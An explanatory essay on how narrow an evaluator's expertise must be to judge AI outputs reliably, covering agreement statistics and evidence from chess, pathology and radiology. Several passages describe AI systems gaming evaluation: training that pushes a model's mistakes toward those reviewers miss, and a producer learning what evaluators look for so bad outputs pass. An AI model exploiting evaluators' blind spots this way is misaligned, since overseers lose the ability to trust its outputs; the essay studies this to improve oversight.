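# How narrow an expert's field must be to judge AI outputs reliably

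## What evaluators of AI do, and how their reliability is measured

AI evaluation means judging what an AI system produces, such as whether an answer is correct or whether medical advice would hurt someone who followed it. Programs do some of this work, and the rest is done by evaluators, people who rate, referee, label or test AI outputs. Developers usually recruit evaluators by broad field, such as physicians for medicine and mathematicians for mathematics. But judging a single output can require knowledge that only a few people in the field have, or a combination of knowledge that no one person has.

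A treatment plan for a pregnant woman with heart failure and cancer shows the difficulty. *Pregnancy in a Patient With Cancer and Heart Failure* (Fadol, Lech et al., 2012) describes a 24-year-old who developed heart failure after several courses of chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant for Hodgkin lymphoma. The drugs lisinopril and carvedilol had partly restored her heart's pumping when a chest X-ray suggested that the lymphoma was back. At the same time, she turned out to be five weeks pregnant.

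Treatments that helped one condition threatened another. Her oncologists wanted to irradiate her chest and give more chemotherapy, which might endanger the fetus, and they advised her to end the pregnancy. She decided to continue it. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, and these drugs lower mortality in heart failure but raise the risk of malformations. In one study, 7.1% of infants exposed in the first trimester had a malformation, 2.7 times the rate among unexposed infants. More chemotherapy could also harm her heart, because she had already received 300 mg/m² of doxorubicin, which damages heart muscle and has a lifetime limit of 400 to 550 mg/m². A cardiologist, an oncologist, a high-risk obstetrician, a pharmacist and a nurse practitioner managed the pregnancy together, and she delivered a healthy boy at 39 weeks.

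Suppose an AI system writes the plan and its developer wants to know whether the plan is good. Most physicians would notice lisinopril in it, because the warning against the drug is well known. It is harder to judge whether she can take more doxorubicin. An oncologist can say how much the lymphoma requires, a cardiologist how much her heart can tolerate, and an obstetrician what the fetus can tolerate at that stage, but a plan could satisfy each of them on their own section and still be wrong as a whole. Professional guidance is also divided by specialty. *Multidisciplinary consensus on cancer management during pregnancy* (Cubillo, Morales and colleagues, 2020) came from six Spanish specialist societies, none of them a society of cardiologists. The European Society of Cardiology added a section on cardio-oncology, the heart care of cancer patients, to the latest version of its pregnancy guideline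 (2025).

An evaluator's scope is the range of items that a developer asks that person to judge. It might be all of medicine, cardiology, heart disease in pregnancy, or only a handful of similar cases. Narrowing the scope presumably makes each judgement more trustworthy, but it also leaves fewer people able to judge each item and more items that no evaluator covers.

### The jobs, and where the results go

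Evaluators could assess the treatment plan in several ways. In preference comparison, the evaluator reads two versions and picks the better one. In rubric scoring, the evaluator marks the plan on each of several criteria, such as whether it stops the ACE inhibitor and whether it schedules heart scans. Other evaluators never see the output. They write an answer key in advance, and a program or another person marks the system's answers against it. The key is then the reference standard, meaning the answer treated as true when measuring accuracy. In refereeing, which resembles journal peer review, the evaluator reads a long piece of work without an answer key and reports whether it is sound. In red teaming, the evaluator deliberately looks for harmful or faulty behaviour, for instance by trying to get the system to write a dangerous prescription.

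Developers often use evaluators' comparisons and scores in training. Typically, a developer fits a second model to predict the evaluators' ratings, then adjusts the main system until its outputs earn high predicted ratings. Training therefore does not penalize mistakes the evaluators miss. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this pressure concentrates a system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper concerns AI systems that do safety research and does not measure the effect, but the mechanism would apply to medicine too. An evaluator who does not know about doxorubicin's lifetime dose limit will rate treatment plans that exceed it as highly as plans that stay within it.

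Red teaming is more relevant to decisions about releasing a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report on the model, lists expert red teaming among its tests of biological risk, along with two uplift trials, which measure whether people do a task better with the model's help. Such tests can inform choices like those described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company released one model in two forms, and the form for general use has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

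Scalable oversight refers to methods that aim to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check on their own. One method splits a hard task into smaller ones that people can judge more easily.

### Agreeing and being right

Reliability means that different evaluators reach the same verdict on the same item. Validity means that the verdict accurately reflects the quality being judged. Reliability is easier to measure because it needs no reference standard. Calibration, a third property, is the match between how sure a person is and how often that person is right.

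Members of a panel can agree with one another and still give useless ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed ratings of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, produced by 16 systems from 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as coherence and relevance. The crowdworkers were consistent with one another, as one crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Yet their average scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.01 to 0.07 and carried no detectable information about which system had written a summary. The system accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores.

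Two panels that are each consistent but whose ratings have almost nothing in common cannot both be measuring the quality of the summaries. Narayanan does not show that the experts measured it, and the panels followed different procedures, so expertise may not explain the whole gap. But the crowd's ratings would have been useless for ranking the 16 systems, and the crowd's internal agreement would not have revealed the problem. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) mentions a clearer case, in which AI agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks. Graders who applied the same pass mark would all have agreed on those passes.

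*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, lists several ways agreement can rise without accuracy. Guidelines can be oversimplified, and deadlines can push people into superficial judgements. Experts with similar backgrounds may also agree because they share a bias. The possibility of shared bias complicates the case for narrow scope, since panelists from a single subspecialty are likely to be more alike than a panel of general physicians.

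Judgments can also be valid without being reliable. If a cardiologist and an obstetrician each list the faults in the treatment plan, the cardiologist might list two errors about the heart and the obstetrician three about the fetus. All five errors are real, but the lists have none in common, so any measure of overlap between them is zero.

### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two evaluators give the same label. It overstates their reliability when one label is much more common than the others, because two people who both say "safe" most of the time will often agree without looking closely.

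Cohen's kappa, for two evaluators, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement that chance would produce, P_e, given how often each evaluator uses each label:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means the evaluators disagree systematically. In an invented example, two physicians, A and B, each mark 100 AI-written treatment plans as safe or unsafe.

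| | B: safe | B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: safe** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **A: unsafe** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two physicians agree on 85 + 5 = 90 plans, so P_o is 0.90. Each calls 90% of the plans safe. If they labeled the plans independently, both would say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of plans and both would say "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so P_e is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Kappa is lower than P_o because it reflects how rarely the physicians agreed that a plan was unsafe. At least one of them called 15 plans unsafe, but both did so for only 5. If each had called half the plans safe and they had still agreed on 90, P_e would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

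When nearly all labels are the same, kappa can be close to 0 even if evaluators almost always agree. If one evaluator gives every item the same label, observed agreement (P_o) equals the agreement expected by chance (P_e), so kappa is exactly 0 however often the other evaluator agrees. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports kappas of 0.000 that arose this way. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters reached 97% agreement on one item, but their kappa, calculated with a version for more than two raters, was 0.027.

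Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, and some prefer Gwet's AC1, which is more stable when one label is much more common than the others. On the physicians' table, AC1 is 0.88, twice the kappa. Both figures are calculated correctly, but they estimate chance agreement differently. The problem comes up often in work on AI safety, where nearly every item may get the same label, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) points out. That paper sensibly reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures. Still, when the rare label is "unsafe", high raw agreement mostly reflects agreement about plans that raised no concern.

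Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement. It equals 1 − D_o / D_e, which compares how much the evaluators actually disagree (D_o) with how much they would disagree by chance (D_e). It is read on the same scale as kappa, and for two evaluators the results are usually close (0.447 against 0.444 for the table above). Alpha is more flexible because it works with any number of evaluators and with missing answers, and it can count a small difference on a numerical scale as less disagreement than a large one. On the news summaries, the crowdworkers' alpha was 0.49, against 0.41 for the experts in their first round. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in a second round, after they had seen one another's scores.

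The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores. It is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between evaluators or random error. An ICC of 0.8 means that four-fifths of the variation comes from the items. James puts the usual threshold for strong reliability at 0.75. An ICC means little unless the variant is stated. Some variants are lower when one evaluator always scores two points below everyone else, while others ignore a constant offset. Some measure the reliability of a single evaluator's scores and others that of a panel's average, which is always higher when evaluators agree at all. By a closely related measure, a single crowdworker's coherence scores in Narayanan's data had a reliability of 0.49, and the average of five had 0.83.

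### A consensus of 92% and an alpha of 0.34

Whether experts appear to agree can depend on the statistic used, as it does in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026). Seven specialists in oncology, pathology, virology and neighbouring fields at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg wrote an answer key for 24 papers bearing on the open question of whether a virus resembling the mouse mammary tumour virus causes breast cancer in humans. For each paper, three of the specialists answered 14 multiple-choice questions, giving 336 items in total. At least two of the three chose the same option on 310 items (92%), but Krippendorff's alpha for the multiple-choice answers was 0.34, which the researchers acknowledge indicates poor agreement.

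Part of the gap arises because alpha is calculated from pairs of specialists, while the 92% includes items on which only two of the three specialists agreed. On those items, only one of the three possible pairs matches. The published median and quartiles imply that between 17% and 42% of all items were two-to-one splits, and that 64% to 81% of pairs across all items matched.

Guessing also produces majorities. If three people pick blindly among four options, all three picks differ in 24 of the 64 possible outcomes, so at least two match 62.5% of the time. Blind guessing would yield a "consensus" on 66% of items across the study's mix of questions (twelve with four options, one with three and one with two), so the 92% should be compared with that figure.

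Even that does not bring the figure down to 0.34. Alpha estimates chance agreement from how often people actually used each option, and the specialists probably used some far more than others. Ten of the 14 questions asked whether a paper supported a particular criterion for blaming a microbe, with one point for each criterion supported. The specialists' totals mostly fell between 0 and 4 out of 10, which suggests that "not examined" and "uncertain" were the usual answers. People who usually give the same answers will often match by chance, as the two physicians did.

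The researchers did not rely on alpha because, with three raters, a single dissenting answer changes it greatly, so they designed their own match scores. Their objection has some merit, since only 4 of the 336 items drew flatly contradictory verdicts. But the 92% figure does not justify calling the agreement strong, because it does not show how often a third qualified reader rejected the majority's answer.

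Neither number shows whether the answer key was correct. For questions that the team considered objective, such as whether a paper contradicts itself, only one trainee supplied answers, so agreement could not be computed. GPT-5, one of the models under test, found five contradictions that the trainee had missed and reported two that did not exist.

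## How far expertise carries from one task to the next

Limiting evaluators to a narrow field makes them more reliable only if their expertise fades as items move away from their usual work. Psychologists call this domain specificity. Experts perform well on tasks close to those they have practised and lose much of their advantage on others. How fast expertise fades determines whether a developer can ask any physician to judge AI outputs about a heart patient, or any cardiologist if that patient is pregnant.

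### Chess masters and scrambled boards

In the best-known demonstration, *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a chess position for five seconds to a master, a good amateur and a beginner, then asked each to rebuild it from memory. On positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

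The chess master had learned familiar groups of four or five pieces from years of play. Chase and Simon called these groups chunks. People can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but each of the master's items was a whole chunk. His memory was no better in general, and a random board contains few of the chunks he knew.

Later experiments showed that stronger players keep some of their advantage on random boards. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments with such boards. The strongest players recalled more pieces than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was the 1973 experiment, where the master placed two pieces and the beginner three. Most of the experiments had too few players to detect the difference on their own. Across all of them, players rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale,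 which rates chess players by their results, recalled about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a real one. Gobet and Simon attributed the advantage on random boards to stronger players knowing more patterns and so finding more of them by accident. Their computer simulation of chunk learning showed the same effect.

So roughly four-fifths of a stronger player's advantage depended on seeing a position that could arise in a real game. That is a large loss, but remembering a position is different from judging it, and a random board is stranger than anything an evaluator is likely to meet. For example, a treatment plan for an unfamiliar kind of patient still contains familiar elements such as drugs, doses and follow-up visits.

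A smaller shift within chess had a much smaller effect. The master complained about positions that looked "unreasonable" or that came in the middle of an exchange of pieces. He recalled 62% of the pieces in a set that included such positions and 81% in a calmer set from master games. But the amateur and the beginner also did better on the calmer set, by 15 percentage points each compared with his 19, so the awkward positions lowered his recall only slightly more than theirs. The chess results show that expertise rests on familiar patterns, but they provide little evidence about how fast it fades within a field.

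### From one patient to the next

Medical expertise can fail to carry over from one patient to the next. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka reported in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978) that a physician's success on one case poorly predicted their success on another. Medical educators call this case specificity. The usual explanation is that diagnosis depends more on knowledge of the particular disease than on general diagnostic skill.

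Case specificity matters for choosing evaluators, because it means that a short entrance test reveals little. Suppose that success on one case correlates at 0.2 with success on another, an invented figure. A standard formula gives the reliability of a physician's average score over k cases:

reliability = 0.2k / (1 + 0.2(k − 1))

A test with one case has a reliability of 0.2, five cases raise it to 0.56, and reaching 0.8 takes 16. A developer who tries out an applicant on two or three sample items will mostly learn whether those items happened to suit the applicant.

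Other professions show the same unevenness. Kahneman and Klein call it "fractionated expertise" in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and consider it the rule. Auditors who are good with hard data such as unpaid invoices may do much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), a study of temperature and precipitation forecasts, found that accuracy differed far more between tasks than between forecasters, and that the predictability of the task was an excellent guide to accuracy. The question a developer asks may therefore affect the reliability of the judgment more than which qualified evaluator answers it.

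### When experience produces skill

In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus among researchers since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) examined which kinds of task allow experts to perform well. Researchers who found experts unimpressive had mostly studied people who predict behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who admired experts had studied static subjects such as physics. In his review, Shanteau found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, mathematicians, accountants and grain inspectors, among others, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. The tasks that suited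 experts had predictable outcomes, gave good feedback, came up often and involved things that don't change while the expert examines them.

Kahneman had studied errors in intuitive judgement, and Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds. They agreed that intuitive judgement is reliable only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had an adequate chance to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before a blood test does. Stock traders don't meet the first, because a share's price already reflects any public information that could predict it. An expert's confidence does not show whether the conditions are met.

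None of this research was about people who judge AI outputs, so applying it to them is an inference. Regularity would mean that an output contains signs of whether it is good. For example, a plan that takes a patient past the lifetime limit for doxorubicin contains such a sign, and anyone who knows the limit and her past doses can find it with simple addition. Whether the plan would lead to a healthy birth is much harder to predict, so even a very good obstetrician's rating on that question deserves less trust.

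Cues that experts have learned from human work are also less reliable in AI outputs. A colleague who writes a fluent plan in the right terminology usually knows the subject, but a language model can write fluently about subjects on which it is wrong. An evaluator who has read thousands of human plans may therefore need to unlearn some habits, such as treating fluency as a sign of competence.

Narrowing an expert's field helps by concentrating their experience, but only until there are too few cases to learn from. Hardly any physician has treated more than a few pregnant women with both heart failure and cancer, so a specialist in that combination would have little practice to draw on. Knowledge of a system's mistakes also goes out of date, because developers replace models within months and a new model may err in different places. The output can also change during the evaluation, since in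 red teaming the system's replies change with every prompt, whereas a finished plan stays the same while the evaluator reads it.

AI evaluation probably fails to meet the feedback requirement more often than any other. A cardiologist who changes a dose usually sees the patient again, but an evaluator who rates a treatment plan typically never learns whether the rating was right, in part because no patient receives the plan. A thousand such ratings might make the evaluator faster but no more accurate. Developers could mix in items with known answers and tell evaluators how they did on them, although someone first has to establish the answers for specialist items.

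Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches came true. Similarly, when an evaluator's own verdict becomes the reference standard, nothing can show that verdict to be wrong. If a system is trained on an evaluator's ratings, its outputs will also seem to that evaluator to improve steadily, because they are fitted to those ratings.

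### Skin lesions under general and specialist eyes

A study in pathology directly measured the loss when a generalist replaces a subspecialist. In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) used 187 American pathologists' readings of 240 skin samples, which ranged from ordinary moles to melanoma. Of the pathologists, 74 were dermatopathologists, with a fellowship or board certification in skin pathology, and 113 were general pathologists who also read skin samples in their practice. Each pathologist read 48 samples, one slide per sample, without seeing anyone else's diagnosis.

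The pathologists sorted the samples into five classes, most of which need different treatment. A class I mole needs none, for example, while for class IV a surgeon should cut away at least a centimetre of surrounding skin. Three experienced pathologists who co-wrote the study had set the reference standard by consensus. The table shows how often the other pathologists chose a different class from the reference.

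| Reference diagnosis | General pathologists | Dermatopathologists | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 6.5% | 9.7% | −3.2 |
| II: moderately abnormal mole or Spitz nevus | 79.3% | 69.3% | 10.0 |
| III: severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 67.1% | 48.1% | 19.0 |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 66.2% | 43.5% | 22.7 |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 29.4% | 25.7% | 3.7 |
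| All samples in the test | 52.8% | 40.5% | 12.3 |

The subspecialists' advantage was large for classes III and IV and small or absent for the classes at either end, where the two groups' margins of error overlap. Pathologists judge these lesions by features such as size, symmetry and how abnormal the cell nuclei look. These features vary continuously, with no natural point at which a mole becomes a melanoma, so the pathologist has to decide how much abnormality is enough. Ordinary moles and thick melanomas fall near opposite extremes on most features, and a general pathologist can usually classify both, so specialist training matters most for the lesions in between.

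Difficulty alone does not produce a wide gap, though. Class II had the highest error rates for both groups, yet its gap was only about half that of class III. This fits with earlier work. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* predicts that experts outperform novices most on moderately structured problems and least on very structured or very unstructured ones. Experts and novices both solve easy problems, and both fail when a problem has no reliable cues for the expert's extra training to draw on.

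Years of experience did not explain the dermatopathologists' lead. Only 12% of them had read such lesions for 20 years or more, compared with 42% of the general pathologists. But these lesions made up at least a quarter of the caseload for 43% of the dermatopathologists and only 4% of the generalists. This fits the idea that expertise is domain-specific, which predicts that concentrated practice should matter more than years of experience. The dermatopathologists also had different training and more often worked at academic centres, so the study cannot isolate the effect of practice.

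Adding more general pathologists also failed to make up for the lack of a specialist. Piepkorn and colleagues simulated second opinions by combining independent readings, with a third pathologist settling disagreements. General pathologists combined in this way misclassified 50.1% of samples, compared with 52.8% for one general pathologist alone. A single dermatopathologist misclassified 40.5%. When a general pathologist read first and dermatopathologists supplied the other opinions, the rate was 40.7%.

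#### Whether the specialists were right or merely agreed with specialists

The reference standard in this study was the opinion that three leading pathologists formed from each slide, with no check against what later happened to the patient. The three had also helped design the five-class scheme. Dermatopathologists might agree with them partly because they learned the same conventions.

The errors support this suspicion. Overall, the pathologists chose a milder class than the reference on 41.6% of readings and a more severe one on only 6.3%. With such a severe reference, a pathologist who leaned towards more severe diagnoses would score better on classes II to V and worse on class I, even without being better at telling the lesions apart. The dermatopathologists' results follow this pattern. On class III, for instance, they made fewer diagnoses that were too mild (41.2% against 62.5%) but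 more that were too severe (6.9% against 4.6%).

In class IV, by contrast, the dermatopathologists made fewer errors in both directions (37.4% against 55.1% too mild, and 6.1% against 11.1% too severe). A general lean towards severity cannot explain fewer errors of both kinds. At least for thin invasive melanoma, the specialists were better at reproducing the panel's distinctions, although this does not prove that the panel was right.

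### The same total, made of different errors

The overall gap of 12.3 points says little about everyday practice, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult lesions. Piepkorn and colleagues cite an estimate that the kinds of lesion on which pathologists disagree most, roughly classes II to IV, make up about 15% of biopsied lesions of this type. Suppose, then, that 85 of every 100 lesions are class I and five come from each of classes II, III and IV, leaving out the thicker melanomas for simplicity. Applying the error rates from the table gives these results:

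| Errors per 100 lesions | General pathologists | Dermatopathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis too mild | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Diagnosis too severe | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| Total | 16.2 | 16.3 |

The totals are nearly equal because ordinary moles are so common that the dermatopathologists' extra errors on them cancel out their advantage on harder lesions. This is only an illustration, since the difference on class I could be due to chance and pathologists may behave differently in a test than in practice. But the two groups' errors would not have the same consequences. A diagnosis that is too severe may lead to unnecessary surgery, while one that is too mild may leave a melanoma untreated.

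Something similar may explain the result of the largest comparison in radiology. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, a systematic review by Geijer and Geijer (2018), includes a 2001 study by Cascade and colleagues of 485,661 chest radiographs at an American institution. Chest radiologists and other radiologists had the same total rate of incorrect diagnoses. On its face, this is strong evidence that radiology as a whole is a narrow enough field for judging chest radiographs.

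The conditions for expertise suggest why the generalists did so well. Chest radiographs are among the most common examinations in medicine, so radiologists of every kind get plenty of practice reading them. Most films in a series that large are presumably routine, and a few difficult ones would barely affect the total. A department can also count only the errors that someone later notices, which may exclude the subtle ones where a specialist would help most. Geijer and Geijer warn of several potential biases in the study.

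The types of error did differ. Radiologists from outside the chest section made more misdiagnoses that the study classed as "seemingly obvious". This suggests that generalists fall behind on more than just difficult cases. Perhaps an error seems obvious mainly to someone who has seen the pattern many times. Either way, a developer that compared evaluators only on total accuracy would have missed the difference.

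### Second opinions in radiology

Most other evidence from radiology comes from studies of hospitals that reread scans when a patient arrives from elsewhere. These studies often find large differences between the two readings. Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies of double reading and concluded that a subspecialist's second reading almost always changed a substantial share of the reports.

As with skin lesions, how much a subspecialist added depended heavily on the kind of scan. Neuroradiologists who reread 1,081 emergency head CT scans found clinically significant errors in four, or 0.4%. At a children's hospital, specialists had major disagreements with the original readings of 22% of 773 referred examinations. But in another study in the review, a paediatric radiologist found errors in only 2.7% of 3,865 radiographs of children's arms and legs.

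The most informative studies check both the original and the second report against independent evidence, because a changed report is not necessarily a better one. *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management* (Lysack, Hoy and colleagues, 2013) covered 94 patients with confirmed or suspected head and neck cancer. For the 30 who had surgery, the researchers compared both reports with what pathologists found in the removed tissue. The original report gave the correct cancer stage in 12 cases (40%) and the neuroradiologist's report in 28 (93%).

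Part of that gap reflects missing information. In the published case list, 14 of the 30 original reports did not contain enough detail to classify the main tumour, compared with three of the second opinions. Many of the first radiologists had therefore left out what the surgeon needed, rather than giving a wrong answer. An evaluator of AI outputs could fail in the same way, by checking everything a plan mentions without knowing what else it should include. The neuroradiologist's lead was much smaller on how far the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, at 70% against 57%.

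*Clinical importance of second-opinion interpretations by radiologists specializing in gynecologic oncology* (Alves and Cunha, 2018) compared the original radiologist's reading with a specialist's for 153 MRI scans of patients referred with suspected endometrial cancer. The readings disagreed on 58 scans (38%). Tissue results were available for 41 of these, and they supported the specialist in 31 cases and the original radiologist in ten. Always believing the specialist would therefore have replaced a better reading with a worse one in about a quarter of these 41 cases.

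Results are harder to interpret when the reference standard is less independent. Sawan, Rebeiz and colleagues (2017), in *Specialized second-opinion radiology review of PET/CT examinations*, studied 72 scans of patients with lymphoma. The final stage came from a multidisciplinary assessment that included the imaging, and the specialists had read the outside report before writing their own. The specialist's report matched the final stage in 56 cases, and the outside report matched it in 40. The two reports differed in 32 cases, and the specialist's matched the final stage in 18 of those (56%).

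The match may also need to be narrower than a subspecialty. In *Discrepancies between primary and secondary interpretations of pediatric nuclear medicine imaging examinations*, Hoeksema, Hayatghaibi and colleagues (2025) studied children's scans that use radioactive tracers. Paediatric radiologists with a focus on nuclear medicine meaningfully changed 60 of 358 original readings (17%). Of the 50 original readers whose specialty the researchers give, 28 specialised in nuclear medicine and 11 in paediatric radiology, while the second readers covered both fields.

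That resembles the problem with the pregnant patient's treatment plan, where each specialist knows one part of what matters. But the evidence is weak, because Hoeksema and colleagues did not determine which reading was correct and did not look up the specialties of the physicians whose readings were not changed. Subspecialists may have supplied most of those readings too.

### How much of the specialist's advantage survives

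Second-opinion studies probably exaggerate the loss from using generalists, because their patients have usually reached a specialist centre by being seriously ill or hard to diagnose. Lysack and colleagues note that readers disagree on about 3% of examinations in general practice, and that the rate can be ten times higher where every patient has the disease. Alves and Cunha's figures show the effect within one hospital, where the two readings disagreed on 31% of the early cancers and 60% of the advanced ones.

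Sicker patients cannot fully explain the disagreement, though. In a study that Lysack and colleagues cite, pairs of neuroradiologists differed on only 2% of scans, although 92% of the scans showed disease. If sicker patients were enough to cause disagreement, these specialists should have disagreed much more often. But they all worked at the same institution, so they may have shared habits as well as skill.

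A second reader also has advantages unrelated to specialty, such as often being able to see the first report and perhaps knowing more about the patient by then. In one study from Geijer and Geijer's review, a second radiologist who was no more specialised than the first disagreed with the first reading on 30% of 512 CT scans of injured patients, though the disagreements changed the care of only 2.3% of patients. Some of the benefit that hospitals credit to subspecialists therefore comes from having the scan read twice.

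Readers in the pathology study worked independently from the same slides, so the effect of getting extra opinions can be separated from the effect of who gives them. Extra opinions from general pathologists lowered a general pathologist's error rate by 2.7 percentage points, while extra opinions from dermatopathologists lowered it by 12.1. In that setting, most of the improvement came from who gave the extra opinions.

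The remaining objection is that many of the radiology studies use the subspecialist's reading as the reference standard, so every disagreement counts as the generalist's error. Geijer and Geijer acknowledge that this may have inflated the error rates. Where a final diagnosis was available, the subspecialist was more accurate in 76% of the disputes in Alves and Cunha's study, and in 84% and 90% in two larger series in the review. These figures come from a selected group, however, because tissue to confirm a diagnosis is mostly available for patients who had surgery, and the subspecialist's report may have influenced who had it.

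It therefore looks secure that a subspecialist is right more often than a generalist on difficult items that still contain usable cues, and that the subspecialist usually prevails when the two disagree. The size of this advantage is much less certain. It may be close to zero on routine items, so we can't apply a single figure from these studies to a new set of AI outputs unless we know how many of them are difficult.

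This would favour sending only the difficult items to subspecialists, if someone could pick them out. Piepkorn and colleagues tested several ways of doing so. Requiring a second opinion whenever the first pathologist diagnosed melanoma left the overall error rate at about 48%, the same as for a single reading. Most errors were diagnoses that were too mild, and under this rule a melanoma that the first pathologist mistook for a mole never reached a second pathologist. Letting pathologists ask for a second opinion whenever they wanted one reduced the error rate from 47.9% to 45.5%, close to the 44.8% achieved by giving every sample a second reading.

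A developer could easily repeat the mistake by sending specialists only the outputs that a generalist has marked unsafe. A plan with too much doxorubicin would never reach a specialist if the generalist did not recognise the overdose.

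## Whether a judge needs the skill of the person judged

A generalist who knows less than a specialist might still know enough to judge the specialist's work, because checking work is often easier than producing it. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay defending OpenAI's plan for getting AI systems to do what people intend, relies on this principle and gives examples from many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. Some methods of scalable oversight, including debate between AI systems, also depend on this principle.

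As an argument for using broad evaluators, the principle needs four premises:

1. People agree on a test of whether the item is good, and an evaluator can apply it to the item as it stands.
2. Applying the test takes less effort than producing the item.
3. Applying the test takes less specialist knowledge than producing the item.
4. Bad items fail the test, even if their producer has learned what evaluators look for.

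### A Sudoku, a proof and a treatment plan

All four premises hold for a completed Sudoku, a nine-by-nine grid in which every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. The checker confirms that all 27 rows, columns and boxes meet this rule and that the solver did not change the printed digits. Someone who could never solve the puzzle can do this in minutes, and no wrong grid can pass. Most computer scientists believe that for a large class of problems, a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot always find one quickly.

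A long mathematical proof meets the first premise, since it is correct if every step follows from earlier ones, and the steps are on the page. It usually meets the second, because a referee spends far less time on a proof than its author did. It tends to fail the third. Mathematicians leave out steps they expect a specialist to fill in, so a reader who can't fill them in can't tell a routine omission from a missing idea. That also weakens the fourth premise, because an author can hide a gap by writing "clearly". Writing the proof in a formal language such as Lean removes most of the difficulty, since a program then checks each step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, which can take a specialist.

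The treatment plan for the pregnant patient as a whole fails Premise 1, because nobody can tell from reading it whether it will lead to a healthy birth. Parts of it pass, such as the sum of her doxorubicin doses. Premise 2 is doubtful because, although reading the plan takes minutes, finding what it leaves out requires working out what it should contain, which is much of the work of writing one. Premise 3 fails for anyone who doesn't know about the dose limit. Premise 4 fails if developers have trained the system on ratings from evaluators who didn't know about it either.

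The essay's evidence mostly supports premise 2. Its closest parallel to AI evaluation is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The essay estimates that authors spend over 1,000 hours on a paper and four reviewers spend about 12 hours between them. Separate committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, random decisions would agree 62.5% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.39. A bigger problem is that NeurIPS reviewers are themselves machine-learning researchers, so the result shows that people in the field can judge a paper much faster than they could write it, but not whether anyone outside the field could judge it at all.

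The essay also names exceptions. Forgers and cryptographers rely on things that are easier to make than to check. An evaluator who can't safely run a program because they suspect it contains a hidden flaw might find it easier to write a new one. Premise 4 is the premise most likely to fail when the producer is an AI system under pressure to earn approval.

### Doing the work and talking about it

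Someone can also know a specialty intimately without being able to practise it. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about that work as practitioners do among themselves. Practitioners normally have both, but Collins and Evans argue that an outsider can acquire interactional expertise alone through years of conversation with practitioners. Reading is not enough, because specialists rarely write down which claims they take seriously. They think an understanding gained through conversation can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. If they are right, an evaluator does not need to be able to do the work being judged.

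Collins is his own main test case. Since 1972 he has studied gravitational wave physicists, who look for faint ripples in spacetime. He cannot do their calculations or help build their instruments, but from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with other sociologists. He then tried to pass as one of them in an imitation game, a version of the Turing test in which a person plays the impostor. A physicist set seven questions, which Collins and another physicist answered. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that Collins had written one of them. Seven could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. The questions involved no mathematics, and the organisers edited out obvious signs of personal style.

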